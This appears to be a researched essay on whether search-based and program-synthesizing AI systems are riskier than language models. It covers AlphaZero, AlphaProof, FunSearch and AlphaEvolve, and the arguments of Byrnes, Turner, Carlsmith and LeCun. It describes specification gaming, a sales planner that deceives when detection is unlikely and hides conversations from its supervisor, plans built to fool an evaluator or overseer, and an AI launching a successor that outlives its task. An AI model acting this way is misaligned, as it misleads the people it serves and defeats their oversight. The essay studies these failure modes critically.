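# Alignment implications of AI built on explicit search or synthesized programs

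## How search-based and program-writing AI systems work

Most AI systems the public uses today are language models, neural networks that produce text. A hybrid system combines a learned model, not necessarily a language model, with ordinary code. The code may be an explicit search procedure, which generates many candidate moves, plans or proofs, scores them and keeps the best. It may also be a machine-written program that people then run. AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017, searches before every move. AlphaEvolve, a newer system from the same company (now Google DeepMind), writes programs and improves them by trial and selection.

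People who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, disagree about whether hybrids are more or less dangerous than language models alone. One worry is that a procedure built to find high-scoring solutions will also find ones that nobody wanted. On the other hand, a hybrid's objective, and sometimes its finished program, is written in code, which is far easier to read than the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Both arguments depend on which part of a system does the optimizing, and when.

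### A language model on its own

A language model starts out as a network that predicts text. Developers feed it long stretches of writing. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a procedure known as gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Written out, training lowers the loss

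$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes whole answers, and each gets a score from human raters, a second network that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

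The finished model answers a question by generating one token at a time from these probabilities. It may first write pages of reasoning, in which it may try an approach and drop it. But in this baseline design, no code outside the network generates candidate answers and compares them.

### Proposer, evaluator, selection

The smallest change to the baseline is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the model, scores each, and keeps the top one. It has all the parts of a search: a proposer that supplies candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule for selecting which to keep. More elaborate systems feed the selected candidates back to the proposer, so that each round starts from better candidates than the last.

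Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the loop with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The goal is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming triangles or four-sided shapes. A simple search, which uses no neural network, starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score goes up.

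Some evaluators deserve much more trust than others. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. A test suite, however, covers only the inputs its author thought of, and a learned reward model is a network trained to imitate someone's judgement. The selection rule uses only the score, regardless of how reliable the evaluator is.

### Tree search over moves and proof steps

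Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero chooses a move. A single network takes a board position $s$ and outputs two things at once:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end from this position, with $+1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. So the same network proposes moves and provisionally evaluates positions, while the rules of the game determine the final result.

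The search builds a tree of possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that earlier simulations seldom visited, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far. The network evaluates the position where the simulation ends, and the search adds that value to the running average of every move along the path. Silver and colleagues ran 800 such simulations per move during training. The search then returns new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often the simulations visited each move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the network's move probabilities limit the breadth of the tree, and its value estimates limit the depth because the search need not play every line to the end.

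Proposing good options greatly reduces the amount of searching a system has to do. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion chess program of conventional design, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's strength may come partly from how it combines evaluations of positions. Conventional chess engines assume that each side picks its best reply, and they pass the single best value up the search tree. With a learned evaluator, this rule passes up the largest errors, because a position that the network badly overrates looks like the best one available. AlphaZero averages over whole branches, so errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues do not isolate the effect of averaging, but the problem applies beyond chess, because choosing the option with the highest score favors options that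 were overrated by mistake.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, gradient descent lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result. The first term pulls the value estimate toward that result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term pulls the network's own move probabilities toward those that the search produced. In effect the network learns to guess in one pass what 800 simulations would have concluded, and the next search starts from the improved guess. Amortized search is the usual name for search results that training has packed into a network in this way.

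AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies the same design to mathematics. It replaces the board with Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every proof. A state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still open. A move is a tactic, a short text command that changes the goals. The system loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

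Proof search differs from chess search in two ways that required changes to the algorithm. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, while the number of possible tactics in a proof is practically unlimited, so AlphaProof samples tactics from its network. A tactic can also split one goal into several. For example, proving "P and Q" requires proving both P and Q. The search tree therefore has branches where any one success is enough and branches where every part must succeed. The value of a split state is that of its hardest part.

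Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's 3-billion-weight network much like a language model, to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. The main stage of training needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so they had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations may not match the original problem, but this hardly matters for training, because the network can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

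The kernel guarantees that an accepted proof proves the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the intended one. Experts therefore translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, into formal statements by hand. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of computing on each.

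AlphaProof solves more problems when it is given more computing at run time. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU (Google's own AI chip) and 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours. For the hardest problems, it generates easier or more general variants of the problem and continues training its network on them. With 500 TPU-days of this process per problem, it solved 58.3%.

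### Evolutionary search over code

The candidates in a search can also be programs. Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a stated requirement, is much older than language models. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the classical version as a search through a restricted programming language for a program that satisfies a logical specification. Such searches scale badly, so researchers used neural networks to guide them toward likely programs.

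FunSearch, introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to guide its search for programs. One of its tasks was online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time, each must go into a bin immediately, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. The researchers wrote an evaluation function that runs a candidate program on sample problems and returns a score. They also wrote a skeleton program that handles everything except how to rank the bins, given an item and the space left in each bin.

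FunSearch evolves the function that makes this decision. It takes two good versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, the weaker one first, followed by the heading of a third version with no body. The language model fills in the body. The evaluator runs the result, throws it away if it crashes, overruns its time limit or gives invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score. The cycle repeats about a million times. The database is divided into separate "islands" that evolve independently, to keep the population from settling on one mediocre idea. Every four hours FunSearch wipes the worse half of the islands and restocks each with one of the best programs from a surviving island.

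On the largest simulated problems, with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The standard rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room, used 3.79% more than that minimum. FunSearch also found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

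AlphaEvolve works on the same principle at a larger scale. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 20 lines or so, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any language, and Georgiev and colleagues note that it needs thousands of samples from the language model where FunSearch needed millions. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list what a user has to supply:

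- a problem statement in ordinary language, which goes into the prompt;
- an initial program, typically a naive solution that serves as the starting point;
- an evaluation function, which scores every candidate and which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

The loop then runs automatically. The language model proposes changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranking correct programs return to the database. A run can last days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

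Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways on their 67 mathematical problems. In "generalizer mode", the evolved program has to build a good solution for any problem size, and they hoped to learn from reading it. In "search mode", the evolved program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues concede that this makes the process harder to interpret, but a mathematician can still examine the final object.

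### Planning over a world model

A robot or a software agent acts in surroundings that have no rulebook. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules of chess, so that every simulated move had the right consequence. A planner for the outside world needs a world model instead, usually a trained network $W$ that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A cost function $C$ states how undesirable each predicted state is. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

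$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = W(\hat{s}_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The planner typically carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed building general AI systems around this kind of planner. It can choose badly if its cost function leaves out something people care about or its world model makes poor predictions. Because it minimizes predicted cost, it will favor actions that either error makes look better than they are.

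### Where the optimization sits

These systems all optimize something, but in different places. Arguments about their safety often run the places together.

| Place | What does the optimizing | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Gradient descent adjusts weights to lower a loss or raise a reward | Before use | Any language model |
| Inside the weights | The trained network itself runs a search for some objective as it computes | During use | A learned optimizer, which the literature also calls a mesa-optimizer |
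| Outer search at run time | Coded procedure compares candidate outputs | During use | AlphaZero choosing a move; best-of-n |
| Earlier search that produced a program | Coded procedure compares programs, then stops | Before use | FunSearch's bin-packing rule |

Unlike the other kinds of search, search learned in a network's weights is not visible in the code. Anyone who reads AlphaZero's source can find the tree search and count the simulations, but a researcher has to study a network's behaviour or internal workings to find out whether it has learned to search internally. Researchers disagree about how much large language models search internally.

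Training can also move optimization from the outer search into the network. AlphaProof's later versions needed much less tree search than earlier ones for the same success rate. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more. Hubert and colleagues describe this as the network internalizing proof strategies. Switching off the outer search in such a system would leave much of what the search had found in place. In FunSearch, by contrast, the language model is frozen, so all the gains are in its database of programs and would be lost if the database were deleted. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) makes the same distinction between AlphaEvolve, which searches only at run time, and TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem at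 hand. AlphaProof does both when it trains on variants of a hard problem while trying to solve it.

### Searching while acting, and being found by search

AlphaZero searches every time it moves, and it plays differently without the search. FunSearch also used a search to find its bin-packing rule, but the rule runs without any further searching. A warehouse could use the rule without a language model, evaluator or database. It would need only a few lines of code that rank the bins for each item and pick the top one, without looking ahead to later items. An engineer can read and test the code before anyone relies on it, and the code doesn't change as it is used.

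How a program was produced does not settle whether it searches, though. AlphaEvolve's search mode is designed to produce programs that search, but in other cases search appears during evolution. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved strategy code for a capture-the-flag contest between teams of three simulated boats, starting from four handwritten programs. They report that the language model added structures missing from all four, including lookahead search. The claim of novelty may be a little strong, since one of the starting programs they list already used beam search, a method that extends several partial plans and keeps the best few. Still, evolution produced a program that searches as it plays, and one can learn that only by inspecting the program.

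### Specification gaming

Suppose a bakery owner wants a program to plan her delivery van's rounds so that every order arrives on time. Her evaluator runs each candidate program on last month's orders and computes the average lateness of the completed deliveries. One candidate delivers three orders on the bakery's street and drops the rest. Its average lateness is zero, which is the best possible score, so the search keeps it.

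This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that its author did not intend. It requires no intention, since a random edit could have produced the program and selection would have kept it because it scored well. The program also did not have to tamper with the evaluator, so a locked evaluation function such as AlphaEvolve's would not have helped the bakery.

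Researchers regularly see candidates exploit the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues describe candidates that get a high score by returning a type of data the evaluation function does not handle correctly. Georgiev and colleagues found loopholes where a condition, such as a function staying positive, should have held everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. As one remedy, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds another AI agent that reads candidate programs and rejects those that exploit the evaluator. This helps to the extent that the agent recognizes the exploit. Measurements are needed to determine how often gaming happens and whether it grows with the amount of search.

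### Use in 2026

Hybrids are now ordinary research tools. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call symbolic methods "already central" to the development of frontier models, which use solvers, search and proof checkers both while answering and as a source of training signal. Bäuerle and colleagues followed eleven mathematicians for three months, during which they ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Other groups have applied the method or its open-source imitations to encryption code and, in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), to the analysis of geographic data. It is much less clear how often a language model without outside search now does as well. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, and Georgiev and colleagues note that a version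 of Google's Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI reached gold a year later. That suggests general models caught up quickly in at least one contest, but a medal does not show how many drafts a system generated and discarded before it submitted one. It is also getting harder to find systems that aren't hybrids to compare against. Chaudhuri counts language-model agents as a form of neurosymbolic program synthesis if they run their own code and use the results to guide the next attempt, and by that standard many of today's coding assistants are already hybrids.

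## The case that explicit search makes AI more dangerous

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. By "ruthless sociopath" he means an AI that is indifferent to people's welfare, and to norms such as honesty, except where they affect its own goals. His argument covers coded search in systems like AlphaZero, but also agents that learn by trial and reward and may do no explicit search at run time. Planning by search is one of his two main examples, and it shows most clearly how the ruthlessness would arise.

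### How search makes an objective ruthless

Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it for years, or works out a new scientific theory. Random choice would almost never produce so many good decisions in a row, so something must explain how the AI found them. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One approach is imitation, in which developers train a network to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, and the system then does what it predicts. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way, from their initial training on human text. He doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't.

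The other is consequentialist optimization, which means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. The system ranks outcomes, and a search finds actions that lead to the better ones. Planning over a world model and reinforcement learning both work this way. Researchers designed both to find whatever actions maximize an objective, so the search will use any method that raises the score unless the objective penalizes that method.

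Byrnes calls search algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". Suppose a programmer starts with the idea that it is good for the human to be happy. The search looks for the plan most likely to make the human happy, and one candidate is forcibly drugging them. In the same way, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Some invented figures make the change from lying to getting caught easier to follow. Say a planner for a sales agent gives an honest pitch 10 points and a deceptive pitch 12, because the deceptive one sells more. The designer disapproves of lying and subtracts 20 points for every lie that a supervisor detects. If $p$ is the chance of detection, the deceptive pitch is worth

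$$12 - 20p,$$

which beats 10 whenever $p$ is below 0.1. The planner will choose honesty under close supervision and deception elsewhere. It will also favour plans that lower $p$, for instance by moving the conversation to a channel the supervisor doesn't read. Nobody wrote a preference for secrecy into the objective. It follows from a penalty on detected lies, and those are the only lies a supervisor can penalize.

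As evidence that these algorithms behave this way, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents and planners in the 2010s, and a 2020 DeepMind blog post on specification gaming. These sources support the claim that the problem is common, though neither gives a rate. He argues that the obvious remedies fail, including those in LeCun's proposal for a planning-based AI.

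He makes one large exception, for people. He says the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, and that evolution kept most humans from being ruthless by giving them social instincts. He therefore thinks a solution for AI probably exists, but that nobody has found it yet.

### Why he doesn't expect language models to avoid the problem

Byrnes argues that even if imitation is the safe source of ability, sticking to language models won't avoid the danger. If language models always depend mainly on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence with another kind of AI that runs on consequentialist optimization and is ruthless by default. If someone does get language models to go far beyond human data, in his view that will require giving them the full power of consequentialist optimization,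 which would make them ruthless by default too. He expects the first outcome.

The either-or assumes that ability has no other source, which commenters on the post questioned. Byrnes agreed that conventional programming also achieves impressive things, though he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. This concession matters for synthesized programs such as FunSearch's bin-packing rule, which runs as ordinary code. If the search rewarded some trick, the rule still contains it, but running the rule does not search for new ones.

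One commenter suggested "sophisticated scaffolds", hybrid systems that insert language models in many places within old-style symbolic AI. Byrnes replied that a scaffold inventing new fields of knowledge would have to keep them in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and that language models are bad at handling unfamiliar, interrelated material there. He said he was disputing whether such a system could work, so his reply leaves open how safe a successful one would be.

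### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

A designer might try to repair the sales planner by having it count every lie its world model predicts, whether or not a supervisor would notice. The planner then depends on how well the model recognizes lies. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this kind of dependence is a basic flaw in systems where one part proposes plans and another grades them.

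Turner gives the example of an AI that is supposed to produce diamonds. An evaluator estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield, and a planner looks for the plan with the highest estimate. A plan that would produce many diamonds gets a high estimate, but so does a plan that would produce none and misleads the evaluator. If the misleading plan scores higher, the planner selects it. So a planner that maximizes an evaluator's score is also searching for plans that fool the evaluator, whatever the evaluator is meant to measure. Turner points out that the same problem would arise if the score were Albert Einstein's hypothetical opinion of the plan, since a plan could exploit Einstein's blind spots even though he is dead.

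The danger grows with the number of plans. Suppose an evaluator is badly wrong about only one plan in a million, and rates that plan above every sound one. A search that draws $n$ plans at random includes at least one such plan with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

A search over ten plans has a one in 100,000 chance of including a misleading one. A search over ten million plans will include ten misleading ones on average, and only about one such search in 22,000 will include none. The table compares this evaluator with one a thousand times more reliable.

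| Plans examined | Chance of being fooled, one bad score in a million | Chance of being fooled, one bad score in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

Someone who tested the first evaluator on a few thousand plans would probably find nothing wrong with it, but a search as fast as AlphaZero's examines ten million candidates in about two minutes.

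Real searches don't draw plans at random. A language model that has learned from human plans may suggest misleading ones less often than random sampling would. But an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's may reach them sooner, because it can build on a slightly overrated plan to find a more overrated one. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's error is large enough to rank the bad plan first, and smaller errors do less damage.

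Turner doubted that developers could build an evaluator that a planner can't fool. He was about 95% confident that they would fail if the planner and evaluator were similarly intelligent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter. These figures are one researcher's guesses.

Turner does not object to planning itself. He imagines a mother who can make her child care about either working hard or her opinion of how hard he works. A child who cares about her opinion gains by learning to deceive her, while a child who cares about the work may make mistakes but has no reason to fool anyone. Likewise, a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the best is not searching for whatever plan would most impress them. Turner hopes that training can produce AIs that resemble the child who cares about the work.

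An explicit search selects plans by score, regardless of what its proposer has learned, so it has nothing like that child's concern for the work. Turner's argument therefore applies more directly to coded planners than to trained networks, which may or may not come to pursue high scores. The designer of a coded planner can still limit the number or kind of plans it examines.

### Closed and open domains

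Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. His argument doesn't imply that AlphaZero is dangerous, because AlphaZero chooses only among chess moves. Chess is a closed domain, meaning that the search covers a fixed kind of action and the effects stay inside the domain. In an open domain, the search can cover almost anything a person could do with a computer, money and other people's trust.

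A commenter on the post objected that consequentialist AI need not be dangerous, citing Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer. Deep Blue wouldn't sacrifice a pawn to save humanity, but it also wouldn't blackmail its opponent or bribe a judge, because it considered only what happened on the chessboard. The commenter thought that someone could build a superhuman stock trader that was just as narrow.

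Restricting search to a closed domain limits the harm that any candidate can do, and often makes the evaluator more reliable, as in chess and formal proof. Turner similarly argues that the problem of fooled evaluators is fairly mild when the set of actions is small, but returns once an action can be three paragraphs of English. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $10^{600}$ possible sequences of 200 words.

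An AI with a limited set of actions can still have wide effects. A chip-designing AI searches in software, but people then manufacture the chip, including any fault the simulator missed, though they can at least test it before using it. A stock-trading AI is a harder case. Its only actions may be buying and selling, but every trade affects other people's money, and a search for profit could find profitable strategies that rely on misleading orders.

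Byrnes accepts that narrow AIs can be safe, but he argues that people will eventually build AIs that can run companies or invent scientific fields on their own, because the market for them is enormous. He doesn't expect narrow AIs to help make these safe. His argument is therefore about search in open domains, such as planning by an AI with an internet connection and a bank account. It gives little reason to worry about AlphaProof choosing its next proof step.

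People might try to keep such a planner safe by checking its plans before it acts. Another commenter proposed training a world model, discarding the part of the AI that chooses actions, and using conventional planning algorithms instead. People could then simulate each plan and reject the harmful ones. Byrnes imagines a world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers, and he knows of no procedure by which an inspector could tell whether such a plan would kill 200 million people. He also thinks a system working at human speed would consult and revise its model about five times a second, far too fast for a person to check each step. An automatic checker could keep up, but it would be another evaluator whose errors the search could exploit.

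### Human-like goals and the sealed box

Victor Levoso, who also commented on the post, raised a different possibility, that further reinforcement learning might turn language models into consequentialists that keep human-like goals because the models began by imitating people. Levoso was presenting the optimists' case rather than his own view. He expects developers to create ruthless AI by accident unless they are very careful or very lucky. The objection is still serious, since humans combine long-range planning with concern for others.

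Byrnes answers by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Since 30,000 BC, humanity has invented writing, science and industry without outside help, and he asks whether the models could make similar progress. He thinks that current language models could not. A future version that could would need to keep updating its weights with its own discoveries, and something would have to select which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would pile up. So the selection needs some ground truth to test ideas against, and Byrnes thinks this amounts to an objective function. Over the centuries, more of what the models know would come from that selection and less from human text, so they would gradually lose the decency they had picked up by imitation.

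Levoso wondered whether a model could learn by imitation how people invent things, along with their social instincts. Byrnes writes that a model can imitate Joe today, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but he doubts it can imitate how Joe changes over that month well enough to master a subject that nobody has yet invented. In a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he adds that if developers built a language model that kept learning in this way, the learning would come from the code that gathers data and retrains the model in a loop, not from imitation.

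Another commenter put the chance of a good outcome above 50% if developers train the model toward a good character at the start and keep reinforcing it. In reply, Byrnes returned to Turner's problem. He argued that if a fixed AI judge grades the model's character and the training pressure is strong, the model will learn to fool the judge. If the pressure is weak, it will eventually fail to correct a model that has drifted far from its human starting point.

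The sealed box is a demanding test, and AI could fall well short of it and still be useful. The test also combines two questions that explicit search separates, whether a system needs an objective ground truth and whether it can act on the outside world. In mathematics, a proof checker could supply much of the ground truth Byrnes asks for. It couldn't determine which theorems are interesting, but it would stop false ones from accumulating. A system that selected ideas this way for a thousand years would be ruthless about proofs, and if its only actions were proof steps, it would be ruthless in the way that AlphaZero is. It is harder to isolate a system from the outside world in sciences that require experiments.

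Byrnes's position is difficult to test on present models. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised at how capable the coding agent Claude Code had become while remaining friendly. But the interview's list of topics describes the reinforcement stage of training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, and if the layer is thin, Byrnes would predict friendliness. He says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from random weights by reinforcement alone, with no imitation, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language and the model still behaved well.

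### AI without long-range goals

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, questions whether developers need to build such single-minded optimizers. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would destroy nearly everything people value. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motives for this concern the AI's own actions, especially refusing to seize power or resist shutdown. Similarly, a person who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now to prevent five later, because they aren't trying to minimize the total number of lies in the world.

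Carlsmith argues that motives of this kind can be somewhat strange and still be good enough, because they need to hold only in the situations the AI meets. He concedes that companies will want some AIs to pursue results over years. In those AIs, prohibitions work against the pursuit of results, and the AI may find a harmful route that no prohibition covers. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. It gets worse the more routes the AI has, which is one reason Carlsmith also wants to restrict what AIs can do.

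When a designer adds a filter that rejects forbidden plans, an explicit search returns the highest-scoring plan that passes the filter. If the filter rejects false statements, the sales planner may choose true statements that mislead. Carlsmith hopes for an AI that doesn't want to deceive and so has little interest in loopholes. A filter doesn't give a planner that attitude, although a well-trained proposer might suggest fewer deceptive plans.

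*Two Tales of AI Takeover* challenges the step from capable AI to lasting goals. Its subject is the assumption that training will, by default, give AIs preferences about the world that stay the same from one task to the next and extend beyond the current task, and that AIs will act to satisfy them. The essay calls this Consequentialist Planning. An AI might instead get each goal from its instructions. Asked to make sure someone reaches a meeting next Thursday, it sets reminders and plans several days ahead. Given a scientific question the next time, it drops the meeting and works on that. The essay's argument turns on the order of two claims:

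- for every task, there is some outcome that the AI pursues;
- there is some outcome that the AI pursues in every task.

Arguments that useful AI must be good at reaching goals support the first claim, but the takeover stories the essay examines depend on the second.

The essay is about AIs built more or less from language models, and its doubts only partly carry over to coded planners. One can question whether training gives a network any preference about outcomes, but that doubt doesn't apply to a coded planner, because a programmer wrote its cost function. The designer still decides how long the objective lasts. AlphaZero's objective ends with the game, and a planner could get a new cost function for every job and keep nothing from the last.

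A commenter on the essay pointed out that a short task can have lasting effects. An AI could spend the first half of a task building a second AI that keeps working after the task ends. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives a reason to expect separate goals to merge. Someone who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so ignores free money that day, will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen argues that competent research requires some long-term goals, and that these create pressure to combine or remove goals that depend on context, though he says he doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Both scenarios require a planner that can do more than its task, either by writing and launching other software or by changing its own cost function. A designer can withhold both abilities by closing the domain.

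## The case that explicit objectives and planning make AI safer

Yann LeCun wants to build the kind of AI that worries Byrnes and Turner, a general planner that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. He thinks it would be safer than a language model. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he identified language models as the systems that depend on fine-tuning.

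Fine-tuning is extra training on chosen examples or ratings, which shifts what a model tends to do. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun complains that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones, and on those a model that seemed smart may produce nonsense. He was talking about competence, but the complaint applies to safety too. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand dangerous requests may grant one that its trainers never thought of. A planner with a safety rule in its objective applies the rule to every plan it considers, even in situations nobody foresaw. Most of the dispute is about whether the rule will give the right answer in those situations.

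### How guardrails change a plan

In LeCun's design, a perception module turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. An actor searches for good sequences of actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail costs penalize dangerous states, and LeCun applies them to every predicted state, because a plan can pass through a disaster on its way to a good result. The actor looks for

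$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \left[\, C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} w_k\, G_k(\hat{s}_t) \right], \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = W(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

where $W$ is the world model, $G_k$ is one of the guardrails and $w_k$ is its weight.

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Its task cost is the length of the trip in seconds, and a guardrail adds 20 for every predicted state in which the robot is within a metre of a patient. The way through the waiting room takes 60 seconds and brings the robot too close to patients in three predicted states. The service corridor takes 90 seconds and is empty. Without the guardrail the robot crosses the waiting room. With it, the waiting room costs

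$$60 + 3 \times 20 = 120,$$

and the corridor still costs 90, so the robot takes the corridor. A check on the final state alone would have missed the difference, because both routes end at the same door.

If the guardrail's weight were below 10, the robot would go back to the waiting room. When a guardrail is one term in a sum, the planner will violate it whenever the gain on the task exceeds the penalty. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition has to make the actor discard every plan that breaks it, and then the robot may find no permitted route.

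In his slides, LeCun calls this scheme identical to model predictive control, which engineers already use to run industrial plants. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) traces planning with a predictive model back to 1962. Engineers usually write the model from known physics. LeCun wants the system to learn the model from video and other sensor data, and to predict an abstract summary of the future that leaves out details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. He also wants several levels of planning, each with its own guardrails. On a trip from New York to Paris, a higher level would plan to reach the airport and then fly, while a lower level would work out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

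LeCun maintained this position in 2026. His April slides divide AI agents into those that plan and those that go straight from a situation to an action, and put agents built on language models in the second group. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". This division is too simple for today's agents, which often reason in writing about what an action will do before they take it. But nothing in such an agent forces the action to follow from the prediction, as the minimization does in a planner.

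LeCun said in Seoul in October that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). At the same event, he dismissed AI takeover as science fiction and said that developers can fine-tune language models, too, not to give dangerous answers (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). This is a milder view of language models than in his 2024 slides, where he said they could not be made non-toxic or controllable without a major redesign.

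### Checking plans before the system acts

An explicit planner has a complete plan before it acts, with a predicted state for each step. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), an online post, argues that this makes the system much easier to oversee. Once researchers can decode the world model's states, an overseer can check each plan and block any whose predicted states include a catastrophe. The post concedes that a powerful enough agent could learn to anticipate the check and plan around it, but argues that the defender would still have a big advantage.

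Engineers can also use the predicted costs to explain past choices. To see why the hospital robot took the corridor, they can read the two totals. But Byrnes's objection about unlabelled nodes applies here, and a commenter on the post raised a similar one. Someone replied that the states might be hard to decode, but that working out an agent's goal from a network that only outputs actions would be even harder. In a planner, researchers at least know which numbers are predictions and which number the search is minimizing.

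I expect decoding to work best for physical facts such as position and speed, because researchers can compare the results with measurements. A plan that depends on what a nurse will believe next week is much harder to check.

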